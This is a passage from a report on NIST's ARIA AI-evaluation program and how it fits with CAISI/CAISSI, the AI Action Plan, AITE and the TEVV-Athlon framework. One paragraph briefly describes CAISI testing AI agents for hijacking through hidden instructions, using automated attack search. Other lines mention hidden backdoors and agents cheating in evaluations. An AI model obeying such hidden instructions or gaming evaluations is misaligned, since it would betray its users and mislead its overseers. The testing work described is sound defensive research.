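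Kennedy and colleagues wrote their paper for a workshop at CAMLIS in 2025, where their presentation was to cover the results of the Arlington event, but the paper contains no findings from it. NIST published the pilot's scores with a breakdown by question, whereas the public knows about the Arlington results mainly from press reports.

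## ARIA's place at NIST after the AI Safety Institute was renamed

On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department announced that the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tests advanced AI, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ARIA kept its name and stayed in ITL because it had never been part of the institute. Since then NIST has published the pilot's results and a manual for organizations that want to run ARIA-style tests, but it has not announced a second round of its own. It has also started two newer evaluation projects, whose public descriptions do not mention ARIA.

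### The change from AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In 2024 NIST often mentioned ARIA and the institute together. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said in the launch announcement that ARIA would support the institute. In the FAQ, NIST described ARIA as an internal effort that would "inform" the institute's work, and said the institute's consortium of outside organizations might eventually help produce ARIA-style evaluations on a larger scale. ARIA could therefore have supplied methods to the institute, but ITL ran it separately.

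In a U.S. Department of Commerce statement (2025), Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, justified the change by complaining that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security". He promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But NIST has no power to regulate AI companies, which had worked with the institute voluntarily under Biden. CAISI's agreements with developers were also to be voluntary, so less changed in this respect than Lutnick suggested.

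The new list of tasks is more informative. CAISI was to:

- write guidelines on AI security, and help industry develop voluntary standards together with ITL;
- sign agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversaries' AI systems, and how widely foreign systems are used;
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
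- coordinate testing with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

The department told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list does not include ARIA's main subject, which is what happens when ordinary people use an application. A week later NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that CAISI would stay within the agency and collaborate with "AI programs in the Information Technology Laboratory". Those programs could include ARIA, but NIST did not name it.

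By March 2026 CAISI was working quite differently from ARIA, which had used human red teamers for its attacks and recruited people to be the users. In slides for the same committee, NIST described how CAISI tested AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, for "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. CAISI built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to generate thousands of realistic files to fill it. It also built a system that searches for effective attacks automatically by repeatedly varying and selecting them.

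CAISI's approach is much cheaper to repeat, and it suits questions such as how easily an attacker can take over an agent. It cannot show whether a person would believe a wrong answer or act on it. The two programs could therefore have complemented each other, but nothing in NIST's account of CAISI's tests suggests that CAISI used ARIA's methods. The closest overlap was NIST AI 800-4, a CAISI publication on monitoring AI systems after their release.

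### What the AI Action Plan asked of NIST

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the renaming. The plan has over 90 recommendations, and by NIST's count more than 25 name the agency. Many were for more testing. The White House wanted NIST to build and update national security evaluations, and to test Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also wanted NIST to consider turning its deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline and benchmark, and to publish guidance to help other federal agencies evaluate their own AI systems.

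NIST cites one of the plan's broadest recommendations, on the science of evaluating AI models, as a basis for ARIA. It also cited this recommendation for CAISI's tests of leading models and research on how agents cheat in evaluations. The recommendation helps ARIA's staff justify the program, but it doesn't give them a particular task or a deadline.

Another recommendation would have suited ARIA better. The White House asked NIST to lead efforts in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture, partly to measure how much AI raises productivity "at realistic tasks". Researchers would need to observe people doing those tasks with and without AI, and ARIA already had some experience running tests with ordinary users. NIST instead planned pilot projects with the manufacturing and cybersecurity industries. For healthcare, education and finance, it planned online roundtables on the barriers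 to adopting AI, and the results were to inform a list of evaluation projects for CAISI. The slides do not connect ARIA to any of these plans.

After the plan called for revising the AI RMF, NIST continued to feature work from ARIA, the program most closely tied to the framework. In September 2026, ARIA's pilot report was still among the technical reports on NIST's AI Resource Center, a website that helps organizations apply the framework.

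The White House also asked NIST to convene its AI consortium to develop new ways of measuring AI. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium on 29 May 2026 and reorganized it into six task groups. One will write "zero drafts" on TEVV, NIST's umbrella term for checking AI systems. A zero draft is an early text that NIST gives to private standards bodies to develop further. NIST had hoped the consortium might scale up ARIA-style evaluations. There is no public sign that it has taken on this work, although the TEVV group could bring some of ARIA's methods into a formal standard.

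### The institute's third name and its ties to the White House

By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the federal government had replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

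NIST applied the new term well beyond CAISSI. The agency's general topic page on AI, which dates from 2017 and has a latest recorded update of 30 September 2026, is titled *Super intelligence*. On 9 November, NIST's cybersecurity program released a draft on attacks against "SI systems" (NIST, 2026), numbered in the SP 2400 series. Comparable drafts from earlier that year had numbers beginning "NIST AI". ARIA's manual, dated 18 September, still has "AI" in its title. NIST may yet rename ARIA, since the program's full name contains the old term, but it has not announced a change.

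Control of CAISSI was also shifting. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

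The Associated Press gave a broader account in November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), published by ABC News. Two former officials said the administration had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The administration had hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in as acting director. CAISSI received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

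Some critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and money. Both reports rely largely on anonymous officials, but they agree that the White House was taking more direct control of the center. Neither suggests that it was doing the same with ITL or ARIA.

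The AP also reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking about it in August. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) came out sixteen days later and invited comments on a CAISSI draft until 22 February. "Uplift" usually means how much an AI system improves what a person can do, and researchers often measure it by comparing people who have the system with people who do not. Such studies need human participants, so this work is closer to ARIA's field testing than most of what the center did earlier.

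The draft shows that CAISI was still publishing some material. But Congress had asked about reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and guidance on how to evaluate a system does not replace them. The AP's main point could therefore still be correct.

NIST kept publishing on AI evaluation, including ARIA's manual, during the months when CAISI reportedly went quiet. ARIA may have benefited from being in ITL, away from the disputes over CAISI's leadership. It also had less to publish that could embarrass anyone, since a manual on planning evaluations does not expose a company's model as dangerous and the pilot report identified its applications only by letter.

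### The 2026 manual and the missing second round

The *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual: Elements of ARIA-Style AI Evaluations*, listed in NIST's publications database, is the latest public evidence that the program is active. According to its abstract, the manual outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an AI application and is meant to show what a "holistic" evaluation includes.

In 2024, NIST used "ARIA-style" to describe the evaluations that the consortium might one day produce at scale. The manual fits a shift in how NIST describes the program. NIST first planned to run ARIA as an evaluation of applications submitted by others, but by March 2026 it was describing the program as "providing resources for organizations to evaluate their systems". This is also a sensible way to continue with fewer staff, since the organizations would recruit the testers and train the annotators.

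Some of the pilot's weaknesses matter less if an organization tests its own application. A developer mainly wants to find the application's problems and does not need CoRIx to rank it against others. A hospital, for example, could write a scenario about its own appointment chatbot instead of using spoilers or recipes as a proxy.

However, the public would lose evaluations that have a neutral organizer and end with a public report, even though the pilot report contained less than NIST had planned. Organizations that test themselves can choose easy scenarios and keep bad results private. Small organizations may also be unable to afford field testing, which is what most distinguishes ARIA from an ordinary benchmark.

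ARIA 0.1 is the pilot from 2024, and the revision history of NIST's evaluation plan for it begins on 21 May of that year. GovCIO's interview with Mark Przybocki, the ITL division chief, is therefore not evidence that NIST started a new evaluation, even though the article describes NIST as "launching" ARIA 0.1 and claims that the first evaluation plan came out "last month".

The article is undated but was online by 14 May 2026. It probably appeared later than June 2024, the date "last month" would imply if taken literally. Przybocki used the past tense for NIST's decision to focus on language models, and the article describes the tree of scores that Schwartz and colleagues set out in December 2024. Whatever its date, the interview is not evidence of a second round.

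According to GovCIO, NIST wanted future versions of ARIA to let agencies and industries adjust the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. A bank might give more weight to false statements, for instance, and a school to harmful content. This would make the scores more useful to each organization but harder to compare between organizations. Przybocki also said that red teaming and field testing can reveal unexpected effects, both good and bad, which later evaluations could then focus on.

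The article lists misinformation among the effects the pilot was meant to examine. If the article was published after July 2025, NIST was still allowing ARIA to be associated with a subject that the White House wanted removed from the AI RMF. But "misinformation" may be the journalist's word, since it does not appear in a quotation from Przybocki.

ARIA's website shows no sign of another round either. In June 2026 its instructions for submitting an application were still those for the pilot. NIST has not published a call for participants, new scenarios or a new date for the full evaluation it once planned for spring 2025, and it has not announced a cancellation.

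### NIST's newer evaluation work

NIST meanwhile began another evaluation, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. It is much closer to a conventional benchmark than ARIA is. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes it as the latest in a portfolio of evaluations that ITL manages.

AITE is designed to prevent contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test questions during training and so scores better than it should. According to NIST's launch bulletin, data providers submit a dataset that others cannot access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them on the hidden data in a closed environment. The first three tasks involve analyzing images or video in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

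NIST (2026) acknowledged in its road map that the program started with only three tests and results from one model, but it wants to expand the program over four phases to hundreds of tasks and automate it fully. A public leaderboard will name each model and give its scores with measures of uncertainty. ARIA's pilot lacked such measures, so its researchers avoided ranking the applications.

AITE does not appear to draw on ARIA. NIST's road map and *FAQs* do not mention ARIA or describe any red teamers or field testers. The two programs share features such as voluntary participation and common tasks because ITL had worked that way for decades before ARIA. The objection that ARIA's designers made to benchmarks in general also applies to AITE. A high score on hidden genomics data is good evidence that a model can do that task, but it doesn't show how a laboratory's staff would use the results.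 NIST warns in the *FAQs* that scores on these tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks.

The TEVV-Athlon has more in common with ARIA. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft on 7 August and invited comments until 6 October. The framework is a four-stage method for designing an assessment to fit an organization's own goals. The assessment puts AI systems through "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to whatever the organization wants to measure.

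In these terms, ARIA's red teaming would probably be an Event and its questionnaire a Tool, with the answers providing data on a quality such as reliability. NIST says the framework is meant to assess the "real-world impact and outcomes" of AI systems, which is close to how it described ARIA's purpose. But the TEVV-Athlon covers a wider range of technology, from statistical models to agents, and lets organizations choose what to measure and how.

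| | ARIA | TEVV-Athlon | AITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it evaluates** | Applications, as people use them | AI systems of any kind | Models, on hidden data |
| **Who runs the tests** | NIST in the pilot; other organizations can use the manual | The organization that designs the assessment | NIST |
| **Results** | Risk scores, not suitable for ranking | Depend on the organization's goals | Public leaderboard |
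| **Latest public step** | Manual, September 2026 | Draft, August 2026 | Testing scheduled from August 2026 |

ARIA may have influenced the TEVV-Athlon, since their aims are similar, but NIST's announcement and abstract do not mention ARIA. Both projects go back to the AI RMF, which calls for TEVV, so the similarities could have arisen independently.

NIST released the TEVV-Athlon draft and the ARIA manual within six weeks of each other, both to help organizations evaluate their own AI. An organization could use the general TEVV-Athlon framework to decide what it needs to know, then follow the ARIA manual if finding out requires human testers. NIST does not explain in its public descriptions whether it intended the two to be used together.
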